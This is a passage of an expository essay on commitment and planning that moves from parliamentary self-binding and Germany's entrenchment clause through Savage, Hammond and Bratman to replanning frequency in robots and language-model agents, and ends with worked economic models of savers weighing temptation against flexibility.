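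Fourteen years later Parliament faced a special-majority requirement, but in a form that didn't test Hale's suggestion. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 took away the prime minister's power to choose election dates and set an election every five years. An earlier election required a vote by two-thirds of all MPs, or the fall of a government that nobody could replace within fourteen days. Theresa May obtained the two-thirds in 2017, by 522 votes to 13, as the House of Commons Library records. Boris Johnson failed to obtain it in three attempts in 2019.

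He then introduced a short bill to hold an election on 12 December. The Institute for Government explains that a bill needs only a simple majority, whatever threshold an earlier Act has set for other votes. Parliament passed it as the *Early Parliamentary General Election Act 2019*, and the election went ahead. The 2011 Act remained in force until 2022, when Parliament repealed both Acts.

This doesn't show that Parliament can't bind itself, because the 2011 Act never required a two-thirds majority to repeal or override it. The Act set that threshold for a Commons motion calling an early election, but left Parliament free to call one through ordinary legislation. Nor did Johnson have to rely on a narrow majority. In the final Commons vote 438 MPs supported his bill, which would have been enough under the two-thirds rule as well. The Act did make an early election harder to get, as a penalty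 would, and Parliament, like G. A. Cohen's lawmaker, had to change the law before it could do what it wanted.

### Germany's short list

Article 79 of the German constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, goes much further. Its second paragraph allows amendments if they win the support of two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the states. Its third paragraph forbids any amendment that would abolish the division of the country into states, the states' basic role in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Those principles include human dignity, democracy and the rule that legislators must respect the constitution.

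German legislators can amend everything else in the Basic Law, and they have done so more than sixty times. They can do this because the protected list is short. If the drafters had protected every article, legislators could never have amended any of them.

The list doesn't include Article 79(3) itself. Some constitutional lawyers have argued that a legislature could lawfully delete a clause of this kind and then amend what it used to protect. Most German lawyers reject this "double amendment" for much the same reason that Lord Nicholls gave. Article 79(3) therefore has to protect itself as well, which looks like a small piece of total commitment, since it settles whether anyone may change the commitment. But it covers only a few matters, and every later legislature can still bind or leave open a great deal.

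Even these matters may not be protected forever, because under Article 146 the Basic Law will cease to apply when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. German lawyers disagree about whether such a constitution would have to respect the protected list. On one reading it would not, so the clause binds only the legislature and not the people.

### Whether anyone is binding themselves

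All of this treats a parliament or a people as an agent with a future of its own. Many defenders of constitutions talk this way. The economist Friedrich Hayek described a constitution as Peter sober binding Peter drunk, and John Potter Stockton, a nineteenth-century American senator, compared constitutions to chains that men put on in their sane moments. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) collects these examples along with the obvious objection, which is that the drafters of a constitution bind other people. Peter drunk is the same man as Peter sober, but nobody who drafted the Basic Law in 1949 sits in the Bundestag today.

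Elster once suggested that an electorate uses regular elections to bind itself against its own impulsiveness. He later withdrew this suggestion, commenting that "no electorate ever did anything of the kind". He also warned against treating groups as large individuals, and doubted whether constitutions can bind at all.

Defenders usually answer by trying to show that today's citizens did choose their constitution indirectly. Rothwell thinks both sides falsely assume that a real commitment must be self-imposed. She calls this assumption the agent-dependent condition. In her view, the core of commitment is constraint, and people often can't control whether they are committed. She doesn't deny that their values and choices affect how they deal with their commitments. But the fact that living Germans never chose Article 79(3) doesn't show that they aren't committed to it.

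This argument addresses the claim that a constitution can't be a commitment if other people made it. It is much weaker against someone who accepts that the constraint exists but asks what gave the drafters the right to impose it. It also moves away from the idea of an agent settling its own later acts, because if a people can have commitments it never made, having a constitution is no evidence that the people has bound itself.

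The once-only result makes the complaint about binding others more serious. The argument depends only on menus and times, so it applies whether or not the agent at time 2 is the one that acted at time 1. If a parliament had self-embracing power and used all of it, one group of legislators would decide everything for every later group. A person who did this to herself would at least have chosen it. If a parliament binds only a short list of matters, later generations lose some choices but keep most, and they can also bind a few matters of their own.

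In other ways a parliament is a poor model for a person. A parliament's wishes often change because its members have been replaced, rather than because anyone has changed their mind, and there may be no single set of values by which to judge the new majority's view a temptation. The comparison works better for how each binds itself. Ulysses depended on his crew to ignore his later orders, and a parliament depends on judges to refuse to apply its later laws. But a parliament can't make sure in advance that the judges have understood, as Ulysses could with his crew.

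## A plan for a whole life, and the robot that plans in part

An agent that could bind all its future choices would still have to work out what each one should be. The American statistician Leonard Savage saw that work as the obstacle to settling everything in advance. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) set out a theory of choice under uncertainty that treats a series of decisions as one decision, the choice of a policy.

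Savage gives the example of a man making an omelette. His wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he offers to finish the job with a sixth egg that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. If he breaks it into the bowl and it is rotten, he will have to decide what to do about breakfast. Savage moves that later decision into the first one by splitting "break into bowl" into several acts, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". Once every act includes what he will do afterwards, the man has only one decision to make.

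Taken to its limit, the theory has a person make only one decision in his whole life: how to live. He would consider every possible policy for the rest of his life in full detail and pick one. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because he thought the task was far beyond human powers, even for planning a picnic. His objection wasn't that the person might regret the choice if things turned out differently.

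### Counting the plans for a picnic

A small invented picnic shows how quickly the task grows. At each stage the picnickers choose between two options, such as the lake or the hill, and then one of two things happens, such as rain or sunshine. Each point of choice therefore leads to 2 × 2 = 4 points at the next stage, and a picnic with n stages has

1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4<sup>n−1</sup> = (4<sup>n</sup> − 1) / 3

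points of choice. A policy picks one of two options at each point, so the number of policies is 2 raised to the power of that sum. Without idle clauses, the ones that never apply, 2 raised to the power of (2<sup>n</sup> − 1) distinct plans remain.

| Stages | Points of choice | Policies | Plans without idle clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 8 |
| 3 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 128 |
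| 4 | 85 | about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 32,768 |
| 5 | 341 | about 4 × 10<sup>102</sup> | about 2 billion |

Five stages already give far more policies than there are atoms in the observable universe. Dropping the idle clauses only delays the problem, since ten stages still leave about 9 × 10<sup>307</sup> plans.

Finding the best plan doesn't require listing them all. Backward induction deals with each point of choice once, so it solves the five-stage picnic in 341 steps. But each extra stage multiplies the number of points of choice by about four. Someone who faces one such choice a day for 30 days has about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> of them, and a computer that handled a billion a second would need twelve years. There is less work to do if most of the past no longer matters. If the picnickers only need to know whether it is raining now, they can write one clause for all the rainy histories.

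Chess is too big to solve exactly. Hammond notes that software has worked out perfect play only for positions with at most seven pieces on the board. In other positions, players and programs cut off the tree of possible moves at some depth and estimate the value of what lies beyond. One method, Monte Carlo tree search, estimates a position's value by averaging the results of many partly random games played from it. Hammond applies the same idea to decisions in general. The agent gives each branch it has cut an estimate of the value a full analysis would have found, then works backwards from these estimates as if they were outcomes.

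A chess program is a complete policy for chess because it can produce a move in any legal position. The policy is complete even though nobody has listed all its moves and some of them are surely mistakes. So a problem can have too many cases for anyone to find the *best* policy and still have many complete policies available.

### Small worlds and large ones

Savage contrasts the proverb "Look before you leap", which fits a person who chooses a complete policy, with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", which fits a person who waits. He finds some truth in both, because looking ahead takes time and there are countless bridges that nobody can practically plan for in advance. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses the proverbs to define a small world as one where people can always look before they leap, and a large world as one where there are some bridges they can't cross until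 they come to them.

People make small worlds by ignoring distinctions. A dozen eggs, each good or rotten, have 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 possible states. A cook who cares only about the one brown egg can use a world with two states, each covering 2,048 of the original states.

This has a drawback, which Savage illustrates with a man called Jones, who is choosing between a sedan, a convertible, and keeping his thousand dollars. Jones can treat these as three definite outcomes, but how much he enjoys the convertible will depend on whether he gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and he will wish he had kept the money if someone in his family falls ill. Each outcome in his small world is a gamble in the larger one. Savage advised choosing small worlds anyway and applying the theory inside them. He admitted that he could not formulate criteria for the choice, and thought it might be a matter of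 judgement and experience.

Many later economists dropped the restriction to small worlds. The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks this was a mistake. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that Savage's axioms require only that a person's decisions be consistent with one another, and that consistent beliefs can still be wildly inaccurate. On Binmore's reading, consistency is worth having because of the work a person does to reach it. He calls the person Alice, and her work goes roughly like this:

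1. Alice imagines each course of events that might unfold, and asks what probabilities her gut feelings would suggest after it.
2. She compares the answers and will probably find that they conflict.
3. She adjusts them, taking account of how far she trusts each one, until they are consistent.
4. From the adjusted answers she deduces a single set of starting probabilities.

After that, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, only saves her from having to remember all the answers. Savage treated his own gut feelings this way. When he met the economist Maurice Allais in Paris, he learned that his answers to a puzzle about gambles were inconsistent, and he revised them until they agreed.

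Alice can finish this work only in a small world. In a large one, something may happen that she had never considered or never thought relevant, which Binmore calls a black-swan event. He says nobody would argue that Isaac Newton should have explored the possibility that speeds close to that of light don't simply add up. After such a surprise, Alice may sensibly change her mind even about two events she had already considered, and decide that the one she thought less likely is the more likely. That change of mind would be irrational if she had examined everything beforehand. A complete policy fixed at the outset would hold her to her old beliefs whether or not she had examined everything.

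### Trees that grow

Hammond's reading of Ulysses and Circe is part of a general theory of what he calls enlivened decision trees, which grow branches that the agent could not have listed. A new branch can appear at the end of a path, so that what looked like a final outcome turns out to be another choice. It can also appear partway along a path, when an event diverts the agent into a part of the tree that wasn't there before. New branches can bring new outcomes and later grow branches of their own.

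Some economists handle unawareness by writing down one space of possibilities large enough to hold everything the agent might ever come to think of. Hammond rejects this approach because it requires an analyst who already knows everything the agent doesn't. His alternative is a procedure with no final tree:

1. Draw the best tree available and make the first decision in it.
2. Delete the branches that this decision, and events since, have closed off.
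3. Use the time and attention this frees to enrich what is left of the tree.
4. Make the next decision in the richer tree, and repeat.

A village well shows why enriching the tree matters. An agency deciding whether to deepen the well adds up the cost of drilling and a stronger pump, and estimates how more water would affect local prices. Then someone realises that a deeper well could lower the water table under the neighbouring villages, so the agency must also decide whether to pay for a groundwater survey. A complete plan drawn up at the start would not have accounted for those villages.

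Hammond also gives an example of someone who kept an old plan without enriching it. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then world chess champion, was playing the program Deep Fritz. On his 34th move he put his queen on a square that allowed Deep Fritz to checkmate him on the next move. Thousands of much weaker players would have seen the threat. He explained afterwards that he had worked out this line of play five moves earlier, and that "after each move I was recalculating, again, and again". Hammond concludes that Kramnik had become fixated on his earlier plan. Kramnik rechecked the plan at every move, but within the same flawed picture of the game, so checking more often would not have helped him.

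Under Hammond's procedure, the agent binds itself to very little. It chooses only its next act and then chooses afresh, and its earlier plan is not in itself a reason to act. It can still make some allowance for possibilities it can't yet describe. If the agency suspects that its picture of the well is incomplete, it can put a value on not having drilled yet. Hammond connects this with a 1974 argument by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher that anyone assessing an irreversible decision should adjust its expected benefits for the options it removes. The weakness is that the size of the adjustment is a guess about things the agent can't describe, and Hammond accepts that his theory gives no independent justification for such guesses.

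### Too many cases, or cases nobody has imagined

Complete planning fails in the picnic and well examples for different reasons. The picnickers know every branch of their decision tree but don't have time to go through them all, so a faster computer or a good rule of thumb would help. The agency doesn't know that one of its branches exists, and no amount of computing on the tree it has drawn will reveal it.

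| | More cases than anyone can compute | Cases nobody has conceived of |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Chess; a month of daily choices | The neighbours' water table, before anyone thinks of it |
| Does more computing power help? | Yes | Not unless someone also enlarges the model |
| Can the agent write a specific clause? | Yes, for any case it picks out | No |
| Can a complete policy cover them? | Yes, though perhaps not the best one | Only through a catch-all clause |

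Some cases fall between the two. The philosopher L. A. Paul, whose work Hammond discusses, writes about "transformative" experiences, such as becoming a parent, which teach people things they couldn't have learned otherwise and change what they care about. A woman of twenty can easily write a clause that begins "if I have a child", but she may have no way of knowing how she would value the life that follows, which leaves her little basis for deciding what the rest of the clause should say.

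A defender of complete policies could reply that a general rule such as "do what is best" covers every case, including those no one has imagined. Whether this works depends on what "best" means.

If the rule means doing whatever the agent judges best when the time comes, it covers every choice because it decides none of them in advance. The man outside the bar can adopt it at his office, decide at the door that a beer is best, and go in. Adopting the rule removes none of his later options and spares him none of the thinking.

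"Best" could instead mean best by the values and beliefs the agent holds now. This is a real commitment, and it would get the man home. But his present values and beliefs may not cover every choice he will face. Before Ulysses met Circe, for example, he had no view on how much hearing the song and surviving would be worth.

Beliefs can also fail to cover new cases, as an adaptation of one of Binmore's examples shows. Alice knows that an urn holds 30 balls, of which 10 are red, and has only ever thought about red and not red. Then she learns that the other 20 are black or white in unknown proportions. Her old beliefs imply only that the probability of drawing white lies somewhere between 0 and 2/3. Binmore suggests that she evaluate bets on white with an average of the two limits, but her old beliefs didn't commit her to that method. Applying "do what is best by my present lights" to a new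 kind of case requires a new judgement about how to extend those lights.

A defender could also replace the rule with a program and resolve to do whatever it recommends. If the program accepts any input and always gives an answer, this is a coherent total commitment, because it fixes every later act, including acts in situations nobody has imagined. But it resembles the resolution to walk on "in any other case", under which the man keeps walking while the bar burns. The program will recommend something about the neighbours' water, but nobody will have chosen that recommendation on its merits.

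So having too many cases makes a complete policy hard to work out, or forces the agent to settle for an imperfect one. Cases the agent hasn't imagined are a bigger problem, because they make it impossible to have a complete policy in which the agent has considered what to do in each situation. The agent can still bind every later act with a catch-all clause, if it is willing to bind itself without knowing what it will be bound to do.

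### Plans with gaps in them

Michael Bratman's account of planning, which he developed in the 1980s, begins with people who have limited time to think and need to coordinate their actions across days and with other people. They settle a few things early and leave the rest open, rather than choosing a complete policy or deciding everything at the last moment.

Suppose a woman decides on Monday to take her friends for a picnic by the lake on Saturday. She hasn't decided on the food, the route or the time, and doing so before she knows who is coming would waste effort. Her plan is partial. She has settled the broad aim first and will fill in the details later.

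Although the plan is partial, it already gives her problems to solve. She now needs a way to get six people to the lake, and if she never finds one she will have to drop the plan. Bratman holds that rationality requires this of anyone who intends an end. Before Monday she didn't have this problem, because the picnic was only one of many things she might do.

The plan also removes options from consideration. On Wednesday a colleague invites her to lunch in town on Saturday, and her brother asks to borrow the car that day. She can't do either and still hold the picnic, so she says no to both without weighing their merits against the picnic's. In Bratman's terms, her existing plans filter the options she deliberates about. This partly answers the question Savage left open about how people choose their small worlds. The woman didn't need general criteria to decide which facts about Saturday were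 relevant, because Monday's decision had already narrowed them down.

The plan also resists reconsideration. On Thursday it occurs to her that the hill might be slightly nicer than the lake. She doesn't reopen the question, because her friends have arranged lifts to the lake and the possible gain is small. When the forecast changes to thunderstorms, she does reconsider. Bratman judges her by whether her *habits* of reconsidering serve her well over time. A good habit will sometimes lead her to keep a plan she would have dropped on reflection, just as a sensible person who doesn't recheck the front door will occasionally leave it unlocked.

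This argument for sticking to plans avoids much of the problem in the toxin case because the picnicker, unlike the woman with the vial, saves time and keeps her arrangements intact by not reconsidering. The argument is weaker for an agent that could think instantly and without effort. Such an agent would save no time by sticking to its plan, though its friends would still need to know which lake to drive to.

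Bratman's planner also has a catch-all clause, "in any other case, think again". This lets her decide what to do in situations she didn't imagine, whereas the resolution to walk on would have fixed the response in advance. The clause works only if she notices that something is unusual. If nobody tells her that the lake has been closed since Tuesday, she will drive there as planned.

In 1988 Bratman and two computer scientists, David Israel and Martha Pollack, turned these ideas into a design for an artificial agent. The agent checks each new option against its current plans and normally discards those that don't fit. A second mechanism lets a few of the misfits through if they show signs of being important, such as a very large possible saving. The designer has to decide how sensitive to make it, and can go wrong in two ways:

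| | Thinking again would change the plan | Thinking again would change nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent thinks again | It finds a better plan, for the price of the thinking | It wastes the time |
| The agent carries on | It misses the better plan | It saves the time |

An ideal agent would stay in the top left and bottom right cells. But an agent usually can't tell which column it is in without doing the thinking, so it has to rely on signals that take little computation. How often it should stop to think is therefore partly a question for experiment.

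### Bold and cautious robots

Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world called Tileworld for experiments of this kind. In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version to test how firmly an agent should stick to its plans. The robot moves around a grid where holes appear and later disappear, and it scores points by reaching a hole before the hole disappears. It picks a hole and plans a path to it, but the world keeps changing while it plans.

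A *bold* agent in these experiments carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a *cautious* one reconsidered at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff measured each agent's effectiveness, which is its score divided by the highest score it could in principle have achieved. An agent that collects 600 points in a run with holes worth 1,000 has an effectiveness of 0.6. The main variable was the rate of change, or how fast the world's clock ran compared with the agent's.

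The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because their plans were usually still good when they finished them, while the cautious agents spent time rechecking plans that needed no changes. When the world changed rapidly, the cautious agents tended to do better, because the bold agents walked all the way to holes that had already vanished and passed by new ones that had opened beside them. Planning speed also mattered, since an agent that can plan quickly loses little by being cautious. Performance also depended on how much the agent could see and how reliably its actions worked.

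These results suggest that the best boundary for a commitment depends on the environment, and that an agent designed for one rate of change may do badly at another. Many of a bold agent's losses come from changes it could easily notice, such as the disappearance of the hole it is heading for. The results therefore also suggest a compromise in which the agent keeps to its plan by default but rethinks when it notices such a change, as the picnicker does with the forecast.

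The robot's preferences stay the same throughout, so unlike the man outside the bar, it has no later preference to guard against. Tileworld can therefore measure how much the robot loses by thinking too much or too little, but not the value of resisting temptation.

### How often a language model should replan

Designers of agents built on large language models face the same choice. Many such agents write out their reasoning before every action, which makes them cautious in Kinny and Georgeff's sense. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is a good idea. They had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from late 2024, plan at every step, every second step, every fourth step and so on, or never. It played 100 runs each of a maze-like search task and Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft.

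In both settings the agent did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency, which the paper calls the "Goldilocks" zone, and worse when it planned at every step or not at all. In the search task, the agent that planned at every step backtracked the most.

Paglieri and colleagues explain this with a comparison of benefit and cost. An agent should make a new plan only if

expected value under the new plan − expected value under the old plan > C<sub>tokens</sub> + C<sub>latency</sub> + C<sub>noise</sub>

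The first drawback is the text the model has to generate, which researchers count in tokens, or pieces of words. The second is the time this takes. The third is the harm done by switching back and forth between plans, which the researchers model as proportional to f × (1 − Q), where f is how often the agent replans and Q is the average quality of its plans, from 0 to 1.

In an invented example, an excellent planner with Q = 0.9 that replans at every step has a noise term of 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, while a mediocre one with Q = 0.5 that replans at every fourth step has 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The better planner has the smaller noise term even though it replans four times as often. The formula is only a conceptual model, and the researchers didn't calculate this noise directly, but it suggests that the best replanning frequency will change as models improve.

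The agent lost practically no time by planning in these games, because the game waits while it plans. In Tileworld, by contrast, holes disappear while a cautious robot deliberates. The language model still did worse when it planned constantly. Paglieri and colleagues attribute this to instability, possibly made worse by "overthinking" and by long records that distract the model from what matters. If they are right, an agent can have a reason not to reopen a settled question even when doing so takes no time.

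The model was told to plan only when necessary, but it often fell back on always planning or never planning. So the researchers trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on 1,024 recorded games in which a larger model had planned at varying intervals. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, penalizing it for the length of its plans. It scored 0.387 in Crafter, against 0.379 for the 70-billion-parameter model, and generated 85 percent fewer tokens. The token saving is more impressive than the small difference in score, but the comparison is uneven because only the smaller model had been trained on the game.

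According to another language model used as a judge, the agent completed only 20 percent of its plans after reinforcement learning, up from 16 percent before, and sensibly dropped 41 percent to suit new circumstances, up from 35 percent.

Other experiments favour more frequent replanning. *PilotRL* (2025) tested a trained 8-billion-parameter agent on BabyAI, in which an agent follows instructions in a simple grid world. When the agent updated its plan every five steps instead of at every step, its success rate fell by 14.96 percent. It took an average of 24.5 steps with updates every five steps, 18.2 with updates every two, and fewer still with updates at every step. Outdated plans led it into dead ends, as they did the bold robots. But its designers had built their method around updating at every step, so the method rather than the task may account for some of the difference.

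Whether replanning helps also depends on how success is measured. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) examined agents that carry out tasks on websites. After replanning, the share of perfect matches with the task's goals fell from 60.6 to 56.1 percent for plans in ordinary language, and from 67.7 to 59.0 percent for plans in PDDL, a formal planning language. But after one round of replanning, the agents completed significantly more of their subgoals. The new plans looked less like the ones people would have drawn up, but the agents had explored the sites by then and could carry them out. In effect, they had followed Hammond's advice to enrich the tree before deciding again.

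Replanning can also become slower as a task goes on, because an agent's request for a new plan usually includes a growing record of what has happened so far. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) therefore uses a separate controller to decide, at each possible moment, whether to replan, under a limit on time and text. An agent can also patch its existing plan or give up, and *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) compares these options with replanning from scratch. If a fresh plan would be worth less than giving up, the agent should repair its plan for as long as the repaired version is worth more than giving up.

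These studies all vary when an agent reconsiders its plan, but Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, vary what the plan may assume. Their conservative agents plan only as far as the facts they have observed allow. Their aggressive agents guess every missing fact, plan all the way to the goal, and replan only when an action fails. In one test, an agent has to find a coin in a nine-room building without knowing which rooms connect.

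The two kinds of agent solved about the same share of the problems. Some of the aggressive agents received accurate statistics about the building, for example that one room lies west of another 83 percent of the time. These agents needed around 40 percent fewer calls to the language model than the conservative agents, though they made more failed moves. Aggressive agents without the statistics saved few calls and failed far more often. Long commitments helped when the agent had good grounds for its guesses, which fits Savage's view that looking far ahead makes sense only in a small world.

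The models treated the statistics almost as facts and wrote likely connections into their plans as though they had seen them. This should worry anyone who relies on such agents in a large world, because an agent that treats what is usually true as always true has little reason to prepare for exceptions. The statistics in the experiment were accurate, so Huang and colleagues didn't measure what happens when the statistics are wrong.

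They also tried hybrids, including one that starts aggressively and becomes conservative after a set number of failures. When the model wrote its own plans, this version reduced failures while making nearly as few calls as the aggressive agent. They advise committing to long plans where the agent has reliable background knowledge and can easily undo its mistakes, such as a wrong click on a familiar website. Where mistakes are serious or irreversible, as in an automated laboratory procedure, they recommend planning only over what the agent has observed and accepting the extra calls. They have not yet tested this advice on real websites or in real laboratories.

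## The saver who fears both temptation and emergencies

The robot in Tileworld may lack information, but its goals are never wrong. Ulysses knew exactly what he would want near the Sirens and only needed someone to stop him from getting it. A woman saving money usually has both problems. She expects to be tempted to overspend, but she also knows that her child may fall ill, and then spending the money would be right. If she locks all of it away, she can't pay the doctor, but without any lock she may have little left by winter.

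Economists study this problem by asking which menus of options people would choose for their later selves. In simple cases, they can calculate how much a commitment should rule out.

### Wanting more options and wanting fewer

In the standard theory, a menu is worth exactly as much as its best item. A diner who is going to order fish neither gains nor loses if the restaurant also serves meat.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who always like a menu at least as much as any shorter version of it, and who may like two menus combined better than either one alone. Suppose a diner books a table for Friday without knowing whether she will want fish or meat. Each is equally likely, and the dish she wants will be worth 10 to her and the other 4. A restaurant that serves only one of them is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and a restaurant that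 serves both is worth 10. Kreps showed that people with a preference for flexibility can be described like this diner, as if they were uncertain about their future tastes.

Other diners would pay for a shorter menu. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a woman who prefers a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning, but craves a hamburger at noon. They give a menu A the value

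U(A) = max<sub>x in A</sub> [u(x) + v(x)] − max<sub>y in A</sub> v(y)

where u(x) is how good she thinks a dish is when she can commit to it, and v(x) is how tempting it is. The last term is the pull of the most tempting dish on the menu. If she eats something less tempting, the difference in v is what it costs her to resist.

In an invented example, the vegetarian dish has u = 6 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 2 and v = 3.

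| Menu | Value | What she eats |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian only | 6 + 0 − 0 = 6 | Vegetarian |
| Both | 6 + 0 − 3 = 3 | Vegetarian, with an effort |
| Hamburger only | 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 | Hamburger |

She would choose the vegetarian restaurant even though she expects to resist the hamburger anywhere else. If the hamburger's v were 5, she would give in, because 2 + 5 is more than 6 + 0, and the menu with both dishes would be worth no more than the hamburger alone.

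Unlike Strotz's spender, Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has the same preferences in the morning and at noon. The spender disagrees with his later self, so removing an option helps one of them at the other's expense, whereas removing the hamburger simply makes the diner better off. Laboratory evidence suggests that people like the diner exist. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, gave subjects a tedious task and tempted them with a story they could read instead. Between a quarter and a third of them preferred a menu without the story although they expected to resist it, and almost all of those who then faced the choice resisted.

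Gul and Pesendorfer assume that combining two menus never produces one that is better than both or worse than both. Kreps's diner, when she books her table, may prefer the combined menu to either one, but she never wants a shorter menu. A saver who fears both temptation and emergencies fits neither model, because she sometimes wants a shorter menu and sometimes prefers a combined menu to either of the originals.

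### Working out the best menu

Suppose a saver has wealth of 1, spends some part c of it now, and keeps 1 − c for later. Before she knows how much she will need, she values the result at

θ · ln c + ln(1 − c)

where θ is how urgent her present needs turn out to be. The logarithm makes each extra bit of money matter less than the one before. By the time she spends, her later self puts only 0.8 as much weight on the future, and values the result at

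θ · ln c + 0.8 · ln(1 − c).

The need θ is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, and only the later self finds out which. If the bank could also see θ, the saver could write a clause for each case and have the bank enforce both.

A person who puts weight w on the future does best to spend c = θ / (θ + w), so the two selves would choose as follows.

| | Low need (θ = 0.5) | High need (θ = 1.5) |
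|---|---|---|
| The planner would spend | 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.333 | 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.600 |
| The later self would spend | 0.5 / 1.3 = 0.385 | 1.5 / 2.3 = 0.652 |

The later self always wants to spend more than the planner would, but she also knows how high the need is, which the planner doesn't. Both selves agree that a high need calls for more spending than a low one. The planner can leave all the options open, rule some out, or fix a single amount. The values below are measured by the planner's standards. They are negative because the logarithm of a fraction is negative, so the best value is the one closest to zero.

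| What the planner allows | Spent if need is low | Spent if need is high | Value, low need | Value, high need | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −1.040 | −1.733 | −1.386 |
| Anything | 0.385 | 0.652 | −0.963 | −1.697 | −1.330 |
| Anything up to 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.600 | −0.963 | −1.683 | −1.323 |
| Only 1/3 or 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.600 | −0.955 | −1.683 | −1.319 |

The best single amount is 0.5, because the average need is 1 and the planner then weighs present and future equally. Fixing spending at this amount does worst of the four options. It protects her from temptation but makes her spend the same whether or not the child is ill, and here she loses more from that than she would from temptation.

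The two-item menu does best because it lets the planner benefit from what the later self knows about her need. When her need is low, the later self would like to spend 0.385, but the menu offers only 1/3 and 0.6. She values spending 1/3 at −0.874 and spending 0.6 at −0.988, so she spends 1/3. When her need is high, she values 0.6 at −1.499 and 1/3 at −1.972, so she spends 0.6. In both cases she does what the planner would have done with the same information, so the planner gets the result of her best complete policy without anyone having to check the need.

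These differences are easier to judge as money. In this example, the saver's average falls by about 0.02 when she loses 1 percent of her wealth. Compared with the two-item menu, fixing the amount at 0.5 is as bad as losing 3.3 percent of her wealth, leaving everything open is as bad as losing 0.6 percent, and the cap is as bad as losing 0.2 percent.

She breaks both rules about menus. Her average is −1.504 if only 1/3 is allowed and −1.427 if only 0.6 is allowed. Allowing both raises it to −1.319, which is better than either alone and so violates Gul and Pesendorfer's assumption. Allowing every other amount as well lowers it to −1.330, which violates Kreps's.

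Now suppose that her need is always 1. If her later self is free to choose, she spends 1 / 1.8 = 0.556, which the planner values at −1.399. Fixing the amount at 0.5 gives −1.386, and no menu can do better. With no uncertainty about her need, the planner can predict which amount her later self will pick from any menu, so she loses nothing by fixing the best amount in advance.

### Where the cap should go

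Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study which menu is best when the need θ can take any value in a range, not just two. They point out that in most economic models of temptation, removing every later choice is best because the later self learns nothing useful. This stops being true once they add private information about needs. They consider only restrictions on how a person divides her own money, which rules out insurance that would move money from people with low needs to people with high ones.

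β is the weight the later self puts on the future, which was 0.8 above. A later self with need θ behaves like a planner with need θ/β, so she can always exaggerate her need. If the highest possible need is 1.5, a later self whose need is above 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 wants to spend more than the planner would spend in *any* emergency. There is no trade-off to make for such a person, and the planner does better to give everyone with a need above 1.2 the same amount. The best menu starts giving the same amount at a need slightly below 1.2.

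Their theorem has two parts. First, as long as needs have an upper limit, a minimum-savings rule is always part of the best menu. Everyone whose need is above a certain threshold spends the same amount and saves the minimum. Second, a minimum-savings rule is the *whole* of the best menu, with complete freedom above the minimum, if and only if

F(θ) + (1 − β) · θ · f(θ)

never falls as θ rises towards the threshold. Here F(θ) is the probability that the need is at most θ, and f(θ) is how densely needs are concentrated around θ. In words, slightly larger needs must not be too much rarer than slightly smaller ones. When the density is smooth, a need that is 1 percent larger may be at most (2 − β) / (1 − β) percent rarer. That is 6 percent when β is 0.8, and 3 percent when β is 0.5, so the condition is easier to meet when temptation is weak.

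To see where the condition comes from, suppose the planner removes a small range of amounts from the middle of the menu. People who would have chosen those amounts must now spend a little less or a little more. She gains from those who move down and loses from those who move up. If the number of people falls quickly as need rises, more of them are near the lower edge of the gap and move down, so the gap is worth having. The two-item menu beat the cap in the two-need example because that example is an extreme case, with many people at 0.5 and nobody just above it.

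Needs spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 meet the condition, so a cap on spending is all the saver needs. The threshold θ<sub>p</sub> is the point where

θ<sub>p</sub> / β = the average of all needs from θ<sub>p</sub> upwards.

The right-hand side is (θ<sub>p</sub> + 1.5) / 2. When β is 0.8, the solution is θ<sub>p</sub> = 1, since 1 / 0.8 and 2.5 / 2 are both 1.25. A later self with a need of 1 spends 1 / 1.8 = 0.556 when left alone, so this is the cap. It is also what the planner would choose for a need of 1.25, the average among the people it affects. The same calculation for other strengths of temptation gives:

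| Weight the later self puts on the future (β) | Best cap on spending | Share of cases in which the cap decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no temptation) | None needed | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.577 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 0.556 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.536 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 0.517 | 86% |
| 0.5 or less | 0.500 | 100% |

As temptation grows, the planner saves more by rule and leaves less to her later self. Partial commitment turns into total commitment without a jump when β falls to 0.5, where her later self spends exactly 0.5 whatever happens. In the example with two needs, commitment becomes total at β = 1/3, the ratio of the low need to the high one. When β is between 1/3 and about 0.575, the planner still offers two amounts, but not the 1/3 and 0.6 she would prefer, because a later self with a low need would take the 0.6. At β = 0.5, the best pair is 0.375 and 0.625, both more than she would like.

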